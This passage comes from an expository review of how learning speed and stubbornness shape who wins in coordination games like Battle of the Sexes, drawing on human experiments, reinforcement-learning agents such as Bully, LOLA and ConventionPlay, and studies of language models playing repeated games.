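- **Suspicion of strangers.** O'Connor let people sometimes open with the high demand when they had never dealt with the other group. With *L* at 3 and a majority of 90%, the chance that the majority ended up with the high demand rose from 20% to about 85% as this became more common.
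- **Existing discrimination.** If majority members arrive expecting more, the minority quickly adapts by asking for less. Had it been slower to react, it might have held out until the majority learned to behave fairly.

In the last two cases, the fast learners meet people who are already insisting, and this is the situation in which learning fast did the most harm in the running example. The third case may also explain how the effect reaches women, who are not a minority of the population but, as O'Connor points out, were a minority in professions such as law when they first entered them.

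The effect depends on the details of the model, so knowing which group is smaller is not enough to predict which one will lose out. When O'Connor allowed nine possible demands instead of three, the minority did slightly better, but not once she added risk aversion. Bruner's effect disappears under a standard best-response rule in which the pace of change doesn't depend on payoffs, because both groups then adapt equally fast. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) uses a game in which conflict reduces payoffs, and finds that majorities gain when the reduction is large and minorities gain when it is small.

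Even when a model produces the effect, the real norm may have another explanation. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) finds a Red King effect in a model of how researchers order the names on a paper, where people with less at stake adapt more slowly. The model can also produce alphabetical order, but the paper argues that real alphabetical norms probably didn't arise this way. Authors called Smith don't systematically have more at stake than authors called Anderson, so convenience or historical accident is a likelier explanation.

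### Evidence

One of the few versions of this idea that researchers have tested on people involves memory. O'Connor describes a model by Peyton Young in which two groups bargain over many rounds and sometimes make mistakes. Someone who remembers only a few encounters may change strategy after a short run of odd demands, while someone with a long memory barely reacts. Young proved that the group with shorter memories gets the worse deal in the long run. If memories differ within a group, the member with the shortest memory determines how well the group does.

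Edoardo Gallo found the same pattern for people who learn from their contacts in a network, where few contacts work like a short memory. He then ran an experiment in which two networked groups bargained with each other, and the groups with fewer connections did worse on average. This result supports the claim that steadier players get more, though it doesn't test the effect of group size.

The evidence from nature is more indirect. In *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, Rubin and Moreau (2016) sequenced the genomes of three ant species that depend on a plant partner and four close relatives that don't. The dependent species showed faster molecular evolution across the whole genome, and differences in population history did not seem to explain it. This counts against the idea that mutually beneficial relationships generally slow evolution.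 It has little bearing on Bergstrom and Lachmann's main claim, because Rubin and Moreau compared ants with other ants and did not measure how ants and plants divide the benefits.

Gao and colleagues cite examples in both directions. The slower-evolving partner seems to dominate in lichens, but fungi that live inside grasses evolve faster than their hosts and appear to suppress the hosts' sexual reproduction. A model that can produce either effect fits both cases. These cases would test the model only if someone first measured the payoffs and predicted which partner should win.

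## Do people hold out against learning partners, and does it pay?

In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs and can see who gives way to whom, but it is harder to see why. Suppose row keeps playing A in the running example and column keeps answering with B. Column may think row is about to switch, may have misread the table, or may be trying to get row to switch. Only the last is strategic teaching, which means giving up payoff now to change what a learning partner will do later.

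### Telling teaching from error

Experimenters try to separate these cases by asking players before each round how likely each of their partner's actions is, and paying them a little more for accurate forecasts. If column says that row will play A with probability 90% but plays B anyway, column's expected payoff is 0.2, compared with 0.9 from playing A, so column wasn't counting on row to switch.

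Mistakes are still a possible explanation. A confused player should make as many of them with strangers as with a regular partner, whereas teaching benefits a player only if the same partner comes back. A teacher should also favour the action that leads to their preferred outcome, and should stop teaching as the last round approaches.

In *Dumbing down rational players*, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) looked for these signs in a game that 76 people in Paris played for 30 rounds.

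| | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays X** | 40, 52 | 22, 46 | 40, 52 |
| **Row plays Y** | 35, 40 | 10, 20 | 44, 46 |
| **Row plays Z** | 40, 52 | 30, 60 | 40, 52 |

Each player insists by playing Y and gives way by playing Z. Row's favourite equilibrium gives row 44 points and column 46, while column's favourite gives row 30 and column 60. If both insist, row gets 10 and column gets 20. Both can also play X, a compromise equilibrium that gives row 40 and column 52. Compared with this compromise, column would gain 8 points by getting its way and row would gain only 4, so column has the stronger reason to teach.

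Holding out can benefit either player even if the other takes quite a long time to yield. By the break-even formula, the column player does better by holding out than by giving way at once if the row player yields after at most 10 clashes. For the row player, the limit is 12 clashes.

Forty of the players kept the same partner throughout, and the other 36 met a randomly chosen partner each round. Terracol and Vaksmann dropped three of the 20 fixed pairs because a player in each made forecasts that made no sense or never varied. The table shows the share of the remaining players' choices that went against their own forecasts.

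| Player | Any action that was not a best response | Y when it was not a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Row, same partner | 32.7% | 15.7% |
| Row, changing partners | 37.6% | 16.7% |
| Column, same partner | 43.3% | 22.2% |
| Column, changing partners | 28.3% | 13.3% |

Many of these choices were presumably mistakes, since people with little reason to teach made them about a third of the time. But mistakes should be rarer when they lower a player's payoff more, and the most common deviation, playing Y when Z was the best response, lowered it the most. Column players, but not row players, also deviated much more often when they had a regular partner, so these figures provide little evidence that row players were teaching.

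The forecasts show that people knew they could influence a regular partner. After playing an action, they rated the partner's chance of replying to it 6 to 11 percentage points higher than the partner's past play justified. There was no such effect with changing partners.

### Did the stubborn players win?

Terracol and Vaksmann classified each fixed pair by the outcome it reached in most of the last five rounds. Six pairs settled on the row player's favourite outcome, six on the column player's and two on the compromise, while three never settled.

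Column players insisted against their own forecasts in 26% of all rounds in the pairs where column won, but in only 12% in the pairs where row won. Row players showed the opposite pattern, doing so in 10% of rounds in the pairs where they won and 19% in the pairs where they lost, but with six pairs in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The measure may also contribute to the reversal. Once a partner gives way, insisting becomes a best response and no longer counts as teaching, so the measure understates how stubborn the winners were. This makes the result for column players more convincing, because the winners among them scored higher despite this bias.

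Having a regular partner helped the column player. Fixed pairs reached column's favourite outcome in an average of 6.2 rounds out of 30, compared with 2.8 for players who changed partners. Fixed pairs also reached row's favourite less often, in 8.9 rounds compared with 11.9, though this difference could be chance. The row player earns 14 points less in a round that reaches column's favourite than in one that reaches row's.

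It is less clear whether teaching raised column's total earnings, because Terracol and Vaksmann report outcomes, not earnings. The extra 3.4 rounds at column's favourite are worth about 48 points more to column than the same number of rounds at row's. Column earns 26 points less from a clash than from giving way, so two additional clashes would cancel the gain. Column players insisted against their own forecasts 6.6 times per game with a regular partner and 4.0 times without one, although not every attempt ended in a clash. On average, they may have gained very little, with those who succeeded doing well and those who failed losing points.

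### Why teachers give up

Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) reanalysed these data more strictly in *Convergence*, counting a pair as settled only if both players stuck to an equilibrium without a lapse until the end. By that standard, only three of the 17 pairs had settled after 20 rounds and nine after 30. Five of those nine settled on the row player's favourite equilibrium, four on the column player's, and none on the compromise. People seem to have competed over the two unequal outcomes even though a compromise was available.

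Hyndman and colleagues designed their own experiment to make it easier to see what a teacher would teach. Sixty-four students in New York played two games for 20 rounds each, with a different fixed partner in each game. Both games had a single pure equilibrium, and no other outcome was better for both players. In one game, 17 of the 32 pairs settled on the equilibrium, and 16 of 32 did in the other.

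In the pairs that settled, the first player to stick to the equilibrium action typically did so three or four rounds before their own forecasts justified it. The second player's actions and forecasts changed at about the same time. Part of this gap comes from sorting the players by who moved first. Most first movers chose the equilibrium action in the first round, before they could have learned anything from their partners.

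Failed pairs also had teachers. Twenty players in these pairs made 22 attempts to teach, each by playing the equilibrium action at least three times in a row, and 16 of these attempts began against the player's own forecast. Most attempts lasted only three or four rounds, but a few very long ones raised the average to 5.6. In successful pairs, the second player usually followed within about three rounds.

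One row player kept it up for ten rounds. The partner tried the right reply three times but abandoned it each time, and the row player gave up. If the partner had stuck with that reply from the fourth round, they would have earned 37% more.

Hyndman and colleagues attribute such failures to slow learning. They estimated how much weight each player's forecasts carried over from one round to the next. The average was 85% among players in failed pairs, compared with 56% to 62% among the followers in successful ones. In Battle of the Sexes, a player using fictitious play with a long history of B's would need to see seven A's before switching to A at the higher rate, and two or three at the lower rates. A teacher who quits after three or four rounds would therefore win over the quick learner but not the slow one.

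Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a player whose partner keeps switching actions has good reason not to rely on the latest round. Players in failed pairs chose the best response to their own forecasts at least as often as players in successful pairs did before settling, so mistakes in working out the best response don't explain the failures.

Hyndman and colleagues then made teaching harder in three ways. The table shows the share of equilibrium actions in rounds 11 to 20 for two of these changes.

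| Condition | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner, both players' payoffs visible | 65% | 55% |
| New partner each round | 36% | 7% |
| Same partner, only own payoffs visible | 33% | 18% |

Hiding the partner's payoffs should make no difference to a player who follows one of the simple learning rules, because those rules never use them. A teacher needs them to work out what the partner could learn to do. The third change added a fourth action to each game, and four pairs in ten then settled. With only ten pairs per game, that drop could be chance.

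Some groups reached the equilibrium without teachers. When the players with changing partners played another 40 rounds, equilibrium play in the first game rose to 93%, apparently because people gradually discarded actions that were never worth playing. Players could not reach the equilibrium this way in the second game, and equilibrium play there stayed at around 6%.

Asking people for forecasts may itself encourage them to think ahead. Among pairs who weren't asked, 65% settled in the first game. Only 25% settled in the second, compared with half of the pairs who were asked. With 20 pairs, the difference in the second game isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to suspect that people teach less outside the laboratory.

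### Teaching responds to its price

*Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) varied how much the row player could gain or lose by teaching. Players could match on X or on Y, and both preferred X, so a successful teacher helped the partner too. The table shows row's payoffs and what happened over 20 rounds. The maximum wait is the longest one that leaves row no worse off than settling for Y from the start. The last column comes from the later reanalysis by Hyndman and colleagues.

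| Row's payoff from matching on X / matching on Y / playing X alone | Affordable wait | Row plays X against its own forecast | Pairs settling on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 12 / 8 | 17 rounds | 38% of choices | 53% |
| 40 / 12 / 0 | 14 rounds | 26% | 38% |
| 20 / 12 / 8 | 13 rounds | 23% | 42% |
| 20 / 12 / 0 | 8 rounds | 17% | 27% |

Row players taught more when they could wait longer and still come out ahead. Most differences between neighbouring games are not statistically significant, but the first and last games differ clearly. In the last game, 40% of pairs got stuck on Y, the match both players liked less.

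People don't seem to look very far ahead, though. Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann fitted a model of a player who forecasts how the partner will learn and discounts later payoffs. In three of the four games, the estimates implied that row players valued the next round's payoff at only 11% to 23% of an immediate one. The estimate for the fourth game was too imprecise to use. Somebody who discounts that steeply will teach only when the partner already seems fairly likely to switch, because then the immediate sacrifice is small.

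Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000) presented an earlier model of teaching in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*. They divide the population into adaptive learners, who respond only to their own experience, and sophisticated players, who predict how the learners will respond and may teach them. The sophisticated players also have a possibly wrong belief about how many learners there are. Camerer and colleagues found that this mixture predicted behaviour better than a model with learners alone.

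Camerer and colleagues' model also explains reputation differently from the usual theory, in which column gives in because row might be a type that always plays A. In their model, row can gain a reputation because column learns from what it has seen, without anyone having to believe in a committed type. They report that their model predicts better than the usual one. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, by Chong, Camerer and Ho, applies the idea to a long-run player facing a group of short-run players, and allows some long-run players to be too short-sighted to teach.

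Hyndman and colleagues see teachers as learners too. In their account, a teacher at first expects a quick pupil, watches how the pupil responds, and stops if the pupil is slow. That would explain why so many people hold out for three or four rounds and then quit, which a player committed to A would never do.

### People against learning programs

When the partner is human, experimenters have to estimate how that partner learns. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) avoided this in *Rage Against the Machines* by programming the learner themselves. More than 600 people played 40-round games against a computer that followed one of five learning rules. They knew they were playing a computer but not which rule it used. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score list, and a smaller group played in a laboratory for money.

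The game was a market with two firms, each choosing how much to produce. It rewards commitment, though it isn't a coordination game. If both firms produce 36 units, each earns 1,296. A firm that commits to 54 can earn 1,458, because the other firm's best reply is to cut back to 27, which earns it 729.

One program played the best response to the person's previous move, with some random noise. Suppose that both start at an output of 36 and the person jumps to 54, earning only 972 in that round. The program then cuts back to 27, and the person has made up the loss after three rounds. People soon discovered this, and some found even more profitable methods. They also learned to exploit a program that raised or lowered its output by trial and error. A reinforcement learner, which favours whatever has earned it most, allowed the highest profits, but only to people who were lucky.

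Imitation was the exception. This program copied the person's last output if the person had earned more, and otherwise kept its own. If the person makes the same jump from 36 to 54, the person earns 972 and the program 648, so the program copies the person, and in the next round both produce 54 and earn nothing. Cutting back doesn't help either. If the person produces 27 while the program stays at 36, the person earns 1,215 and the program 1,620, so the program keeps producing 36. On average, the imitator earned more than the people who played against it.

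Commitment works on a learner that looks for its own best reply, which an imitator doesn't do. In Battle of the Sexes, an imitator that gave way would see its partner earn twice as much by holding out, and would start holding out too.

Dürsch and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people played this kind of game against each other and were much less aggressive. According to Terracol and Vaksmann, those players behaved like ordinary adaptive learners and did not teach. So people who readily exploit a program may still treat one another more gently, perhaps because it is easier to be aggressive when no other person loses.

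### Taking turns

Many pairs in repeated Battle of the Sexes end the conflict by alternating between their favourite outcomes. In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) had about 20 pairs play 40 rounds in each of four conditions. In the symmetric version, players got 15 from their favourite match, 9 from the other and nothing from a mismatch, so alternating earned each player an average of 12 a round. In the unequal version, row's favourite match paid row 20 and column 10, column's favourite paid row 9 and column 17, and a mismatch paid each player 3. Some players saw both sets of payoffs and others saw only their own.

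| Payoffs | Partner's payoffs | Settled on one match | Alternated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Visible | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Symmetric | Hidden | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Unequal | Visible | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Unequal | Hidden | 65% | 5% | 30% |

Alternation was more common when players could see what the partner stood to gain. Each pair accounts for about five percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The table probably understates alternation, because Arifovic and Ledyard classified pairs by their last four rounds. A pair that swapped every five rounds could count as having settled on one match, and something like this happened in 16% of pairs.

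Often one player alternated from the start and the other soon joined in, so people teach alternation too. Standard learning rules, such as fictitious play and reinforcement learning, settle on one match and never learn to alternate. To reproduce what people did, Arifovic and Ledyard had to give some of their simulated players the idea of alternating in advance.

A committed player does worse than it could against a partner who alternates. If row always plays A while column alternates, they match in half the rounds, and row averages 1 instead of the 1.5 it could get by alternating in step with column. Column also loses by continuing to alternate, since it averages only 0.5, half of what it would get by always playing A.

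*Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game* (Cason, Lau and Mui, 2012) studied how turn taking spreads. In the game, two people each choose between a good fishing spot and a bad one, and split the catch if they choose the same spot. The good spot was worth 98 and the bad one 42 in a low-conflict version, and 120 and 20 in a high-conflict version. Unlike in Battle of the Sexes, the good spot is the better choice whatever the other person does. Anyone who goes to the bad spot therefore gives up some immediate payoff, so researchers can detect teaching without collecting forecasts.

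The 192 participants in Hong Kong each played with seven partners in turn, and each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. In games that lasted more than four rounds, 40% of pairs in the low-conflict version took turns, compared with 19% in the high-conflict version. Taking turns earned an average of 70 a round in both versions, but a person who offered the first turn to a partner who didn't reciprocate lost 7 in the low-conflict version and 40 in the high-conflict version.

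Experience with taking turns mattered even more. When neither person had taken turns with an earlier partner, only 20% of low-conflict pairs and 7% of high-conflict pairs took turns, compared with every pair in which both people had. Some of this difference must be selection, since people who like taking turns are more likely to have done it before. But Cason and colleagues could identify a teacher in 42 turn-taking pairs where only one person had experience, and in 29 of them the teacher was the experienced person.

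These lessons were usually short. Most often, one person took the bad spot in the first round and the other took it in the second. In one exceptional case, the teacher alternated for 11 rounds while the partner stayed at the good spot, and the partner began to take turns only after the teacher had apparently given up. Pairs that started taking turns rarely stopped, doing so in only nine of the 664 games.

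## What happens when fixed strategies meet learning programs?

Researchers have to guess what people are thinking when they play against programs. If researchers replace the person with a fixed strategy, they know exactly how both sides choose and can repeat the encounter hundreds of times. Littman and Stone did this in 2001, and much of the later work on inflexible programs builds on their paper. They were interested in auctions of radio licences, where bidders can't legally agree not to compete for the same licences but can threaten one another through their bids.

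### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone designed two strategies for leading a learner. One of them, Bully, always repeats the single action that gives it the highest payoff when the partner best-responds. This choice of action assumes that a partner with several equally good replies will pick the one worst for Bully, the opposite of the usual Stackelberg convention.

Godfather offers its partner a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, and starts by playing its own half. If the partner doesn't play the other half, Godfather punishes it in the next round by limiting it to its guaranteed payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this amounts to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

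Littman and Stone had each strategy play 30,000 rounds against a Q-learner, recorded the average payoff over the last 5,000 rounds, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They used simple Q-learners and Q-learners that also remembered their own previous action, so they could learn that their current action affected the next round. The table shows what each strategy in the last three columns earned.

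| Game | Partner | Q-learner of the same kind | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Simple Q-learner | 2.452 | 3.375 | 2.849 |
| Chicken | Q-learner with memory | 2.868 | 3.374 | 2.948 |
| Assurance game | Simple Q-learner | 1.431 | 2.850 | 1.387 |
| Assurance game | Q-learner with memory | 1.662 | 2.850 | 2.805 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Simple Q-learner | 1.179 | 1.202 | 1.383 |
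| Prisoner's Dilemma | Q-learner with memory | 1.204 | 1.198 | 2.947 |

Bully did best in Chicken and the assurance game. The Q-learners chose at random in a tenth of rounds. If they gave way in all other rounds of Chicken, they would crash into Bully 5% of the time, and Bully would average 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. Bully earned exactly that, so by the end the learners were giving way whenever they weren't choosing at random.

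The payoffs of two simple Q-learners in Chicken had a standard deviation of 0.703, because chance usually decided which one ended up going straight. Q-learners with memory mostly swerved together. Every few dozen rounds, one tried going straight, gained from it briefly, and went back to swerving once its partner had adjusted.

Godfather needs a partner that can connect a punishment with its own move a round earlier. In the assurance game, Godfather did no better than an ordinary learner when playing against the simple Q-learner, but nearly as well as Bully when playing against the one with memory. Memory mattered even more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Bully defected and Godfather got almost full cooperation from the learner with memory.

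Battle of the Sexes was not among the games (the fourth was one in which cooperating is always best). In the running example, Godfather's threat would be milder than Bully's. If Godfather insisted on A and column refused, it would hold column to its minmax payoff of 2/3 a round. Bully would keep playing A, so column would get nothing while it refused.

Littman and Stone also point out that two Bullies in Chicken would crash forever, while two Godfathers would both swerve. They conclude that a program can't determine in advance whether to lead or follow an unknown partner.

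### Learners that aim higher

A Q-learner ends up with whatever payoff Bully leaves it. In *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2011) designed a program, M-Qubed, to also look for better compromises. It estimates the long-run value of each action given what both players did in the last round. The estimates start at the highest possible value, so M-Qubed keeps trying for good outcomes until experience lowers the estimates. If its losses grow too large, it switches to the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff.

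Crandall and Goodrich entered M-Qubed in a tournament with 16 other learning algorithms, in which each pair played 300,000 rounds of each game. None of the algorithms had access to its partner's payoffs. M-Qubed had the highest average over twelve games, but it did worst in games where a player can profit by what Crandall and Goodrich call "bullying" its partners.

One of those games is the running example with every payoff halved. Converted to the running example's units, fictitious play came first with an average of 1.88 a round, and M-Qubed came eleventh with 1.33. To average 1.88, fictitious play must have reached the match with its highest payoff in at least 87% of rounds. Crandall and Goodrich note that the successful algorithms were those that kept playing the action with their highest payoff.

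Nobody designed fictitious play to be inflexible. It probably won because it never experiments and because each new observation shifts its estimate less than the one before, so most partners gave in first. In a second tournament, where successful algorithms spread through a population, it displaced all the others in this game. Its average payoff must have fallen as it spread, since two copies of it can't average more than 1.5 each.

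M-Qubed could also take thousands of rounds to learn. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, tried to speed up learning with programs that choose among ready-made strategies. Some of these strategies follow, while others lead by aiming for an outcome and punishing a partner who gains by departing from it. That outcome can be a single match or alternation between two.

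Crandall judges such a program by its disappointment, which is how much more it would have earned by always following its best available strategy, given how the partner would have reacted. Regret doesn't account for that reaction, so a column player that gives way at once to a partner that would have switched after five rounds has no regret, but in a long game it has high disappointment. The two measures are the same against Bully, because Bully doesn't react to what its partner does.

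No program can avoid disappointment with every possible partner, as Loftin and Oliehoek's result would suggest. Crandall therefore tested programs against twelve partners, including versions of Bully and Godfather, in ten games, one of them a Battle of the Sexes.

He improved the programs by setting each one's initial aspiration to the most that any of its strategies could earn. Each program considers only strategies that could meet its aspiration, which then moves towards what the program actually earns. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, all four modified programs had an average disappointment below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds.

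The ambition is a drawback against Bully. One of the modified programs did worse over the first 100 rounds than the original, because it took a long time to consider the strategy that gives way. The running example gives a rough idea of why. If column aspires to 2 at first, moves its aspiration 1% of the way towards its earnings each round, and earns nothing while it keeps playing B, its aspiration takes 69 rounds to fall to 1, which is what it can get from a partner who always plays A. Any earnings from other experiments in the meantime would make this take longer.

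Bully also has a weakness, because it must know what its partner wants. Crandall ran a tournament of random games in which players misjudged each other's payoffs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.30 in the errors. Bully and Godfather earned substantially less than with accurate information, while his own programs, which kept testing many strategies, lost little. In the running example, independent errors of these sizes would lead a simple Bully to misjudge column's best reply to A about 1% of the time with the smaller errors and 12% with the larger ones.

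Airiau and Sen (2006), in *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games*, changed the rules of the game instead. Before each round, either player may offer to commit to an action, which the other then sees before choosing. If both offer, a coin toss decides who commits. In Battle of the Sexes, it is an equilibrium for both players to always offer to commit to their own favourite action. In the running example, each would then average 1.5, while a player who stopped offering would get only 1. The coin toss prevents two commitments from clashing, but someone outside the game has to run it and enforce the result.

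### Anticipating how the partner learns

Bully assumes that its partner will end up playing a best reply and ignores how the partner gets there. Other programs learn to influence how their partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) sort the methods for training such programs into two groups.

Methods in the first group calculate how an agent's behaviour will affect its partner's next update. The best known is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017.

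Here is the basic idea in the running example. Say that row plays A with probability *x* = 0.9 and column with probability *y* = 0.1, and that each adjusts its own probability in whichever direction raises its payoff. Row's expected payoff is 2*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which changes with *x* at a rate of 3*y* − 1, or −0.7. An ordinary learner would therefore start to give way. But column is about to give way as well, raising *y* by *η*(3*x* − 2), where *η* is its step size. If row instead maximises its payoff after column's step, the rate becomes

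3[*y* + *η*(3*x* − 2)] − 1 + 3*η*(3*x* − 1) = −0.7 + 7.2*η*.

The last term on the left is there because the column player moves further when the row player insists more. If *η* is above about 0.1, the rate is positive and the row player becomes more insistent.

Now suppose column makes the same calculation about row. With a step size of 0.2, both players become more insistent until they never match, because each wrongly models the other as an ordinary learner. Weis and colleagues mention this kind of inconsistency as a drawback of the first group, along with its need for rigid assumptions about the partner's learning rule.

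Methods in the second group don't need a formula for the partner's updates. A program plays through many of these updates and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns more reward over the whole period. One side must learn slowly and the other fast, so the designer has to decide in advance which side will shape the other.

Weis and colleagues found that neither approach was needed to get one program to exploit another's learning. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, which isn't a coordination game, in episodes of 100 rounds. First they trained an agent against a wide range of simple random strategies. The agent learned to work out what kind of partner it had within an episode and move towards the best reply. Researchers call this in-context learning because the agent adapts to what it has seen without changing its parameters.

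They then froze those parameters and trained a second agent against the first. The second agent learned to extort the first, steering it into cooperating on terms that gave the second agent the larger share. The first agent was still flexible despite its frozen parameters because it adapted within each episode, and the second agent exploited that adaptation.

Extortion is harder than what Bully does, because the extorter had to make its own cooperation depend on its partner's. Always defecting would only have taught the frozen agent to defect, whereas repeating A would be enough in Battle of the Sexes.

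When two extorters trained against each other, each pressured the other into cooperating more. Agents that trained from the start against a mixture of learners and simple strategies also came to cooperate, but they defected if they met only one other learner or were told what kind of partner they had. Mutual pressure might not work as well in a coordination game. Two players can both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but if each persuades the other to give way in Battle of the Sexes, they still fail to coordinate.

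### Probing before settling

Programs for working with unfamiliar partners often train with partners that each stick to one strategy. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, observe that this produces followers. Such a program adopts whatever convention its partner seems to have, even a bad one, because none of its training partners could change.

Two followers can also get stuck, which is the reverse of two Bullies clashing but just as unproductive. In one of Sriraman and colleagues' tasks, two agents use various tools to assemble an object that can be made in five ways. Agents trained by the usual methods often repeated actions that committed them to nothing, each waiting for the other to start.

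ConventionPlay adds training partners that can follow some conventions but not others. The agent has to find out whether its partner can switch to a better convention, so it learns to probe. In a matching game, it plays a better action for a few rounds and gives way if the partner doesn't follow. Unlike a LOLA agent, it doesn't need a model of the partner's learning rule.

These scores come from the versions of two tasks in which every convention has a different value, and they are adjusted for the rewards available.

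| Task | Partners | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fixed | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Matching game | Able to adapt | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Assembly task | Fixed | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Assembly task | Able to adapt | 53.7 | 14.5 |

Sriraman and colleagues report that probing generally gains 10–50% with adaptive partners and loses up to 5% with fixed ones. The gain was far larger in the assembly task with adaptive partners, because the other methods deadlocked so often there. Probing generally helped little when all conventions were equally valuable.

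Against a partner fixed on the worst convention in the matching game, ConventionPlay probed for three to six rounds, while most other methods switched to the partner's convention within three. The human teachers in Hyndman and colleagues' experiments usually persisted for about as long as ConventionPlay. Three to six rounds would be too short to teach the fictitious player with ten imagined B's, which takes 21 rounds to switch. ConventionPlay would treat that player as fixed and settle for the worse convention.

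In all these tasks the two agents receive the same reward, so a probe is an attempt to help both. In Battle of the Sexes, the column player would probe to get the larger share, and a row player who recognised this might have reason not to give in.

### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play these games from a written description. The prompt usually gives the payoffs and lists what happened in earlier rounds. The model's parameters stay fixed during the game, so any adaptation comes from the information in the prompt.

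In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used a ten-round Battle of the Sexes in which matching on an option gave 10 points to the player who preferred it and 7 to the other. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored best of the five models they tested, but it did badly with a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in every round, so the two matched only half the time.

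When GPT-4 keeps choosing its preferred option against a program that alternates between the two options, GPT-4 earns 50 points over ten rounds and the program earns 35. Each would have earned 85 if they had taken turns. Akata and colleagues tried different letters for the options and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, and GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option every time.

GPT-4 was not a fully committed player, however. It did well with programs that always chose the same option, and it occasionally yielded to an older OpenAI model that often stuck to its own preferred option. GPT-4 could also predict its partners' moves but had trouble acting on its predictions. It coordinated better when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own. The same prompt improved its coordination with human players and made them more likely to think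 they were playing a person.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that act as agents, still uses GPT-4 as its example of how models play the Battle of the Sexes, but other models have behaved quite differently. *FAIRGAME* (2025), which introduces software for running such games, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated game. GPT-4o coordinated moderately well and Mistral Large somewhat less, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

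These scores measure only how often the players matched. A pair in which one model always yields would score as well as a pair that takes turns, although the yielding model would earn much less.

The wording of the prompt also matters. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) ran the game in different languages, with and without messages between the players. Results varied far more between languages and models in Battle of the Sexes than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though Battle of the Sexes had fewer runs. Pairs of models told to be selfish earned less, as one would expect if both insisted on their own preferred outcome.

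More recent models seem fairly similar in how well they coordinate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including repeated versions of Battle of the Sexes. Pooled across the coordination games, the models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. Their cooperation rates in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's willingness to cooperate in those games may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can coordinate. The pooled rates also don't show which models insist on their preferred outcome and which give way.

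Copies of the same model have particular difficulty with a single round of Battle of the Sexes. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies in one-shot games without communication, with each copy knowing that its partner was a copy. They earned more than in the Nash equilibrium in most types of two-player game, but open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) earned less than in equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes and anti-coordination games.

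Thinking alike helps when both players want the same match, but it can hurt in Battle of the Sexes, because two copies fail to match if both insist or both are generous. In the running example, copies that each insist with probability *h* earn an average of 3*h*(1 − *h*). This is 0.75 if each tosses its own coin, 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, and 0 if *h* is 0 or 1. To average 1.5, they would need a rule that treats them differently, such as always matching on the row player's favourite.

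## What can a learner do against a player who will not adapt?

A column player that has learned to match row on A earns 1 a round and has no regret, because playing B instead would earn it 0. But it would earn 2 a round if both had settled on B, and row alone decided which action they settled on.

Regret doesn't measure this loss. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, propose a measure that, like Crandall's disappointment, accounts for how the partner would have reacted to different play. They object to the assumption that a change in the learner's play affects only the next few rounds. For example, suppose the row and column players each copy the other's last action and both start with A. They match on A forever. But if the column player plays B in the first round, they mismatch in every round from then on, although neither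 remembers more than one round.

By this measure, column has lost more than the rounds it spent learning only if row would have acted differently with a different partner.

### Is this exploitation?

Computer scientists who study manipulation tend to think that a row player who always plays A isn't manipulating the column player. Column gets the best payoff available to it, which is more than the 2/3 it would get in the mixed equilibrium. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call a learner non-manipulable if its opponent can do no better than to repeat one fixed strategy throughout. By this definition, always playing A isn't manipulation, because repeating one strategy is what a non-manipulable learner is supposed to induce its opponent to do.

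DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, define exploitability in a way that supports the opposite answer. A learner is exploitable if its opponent has an incentive to play in a way that keeps the learner from getting more than some "fair" value. If the fair value is 1.5, a column player who always gives way is exploitable, because giving way rewards the row player for holding column to a payoff of 1.

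There is a principled reason to choose 1.5 here. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out that in a symmetric Battle of the Sexes, tossing a fair coin maximises the total payoff and gives both players the same expected payoff. It is the fair choice under every standard that ignores the players' identities.

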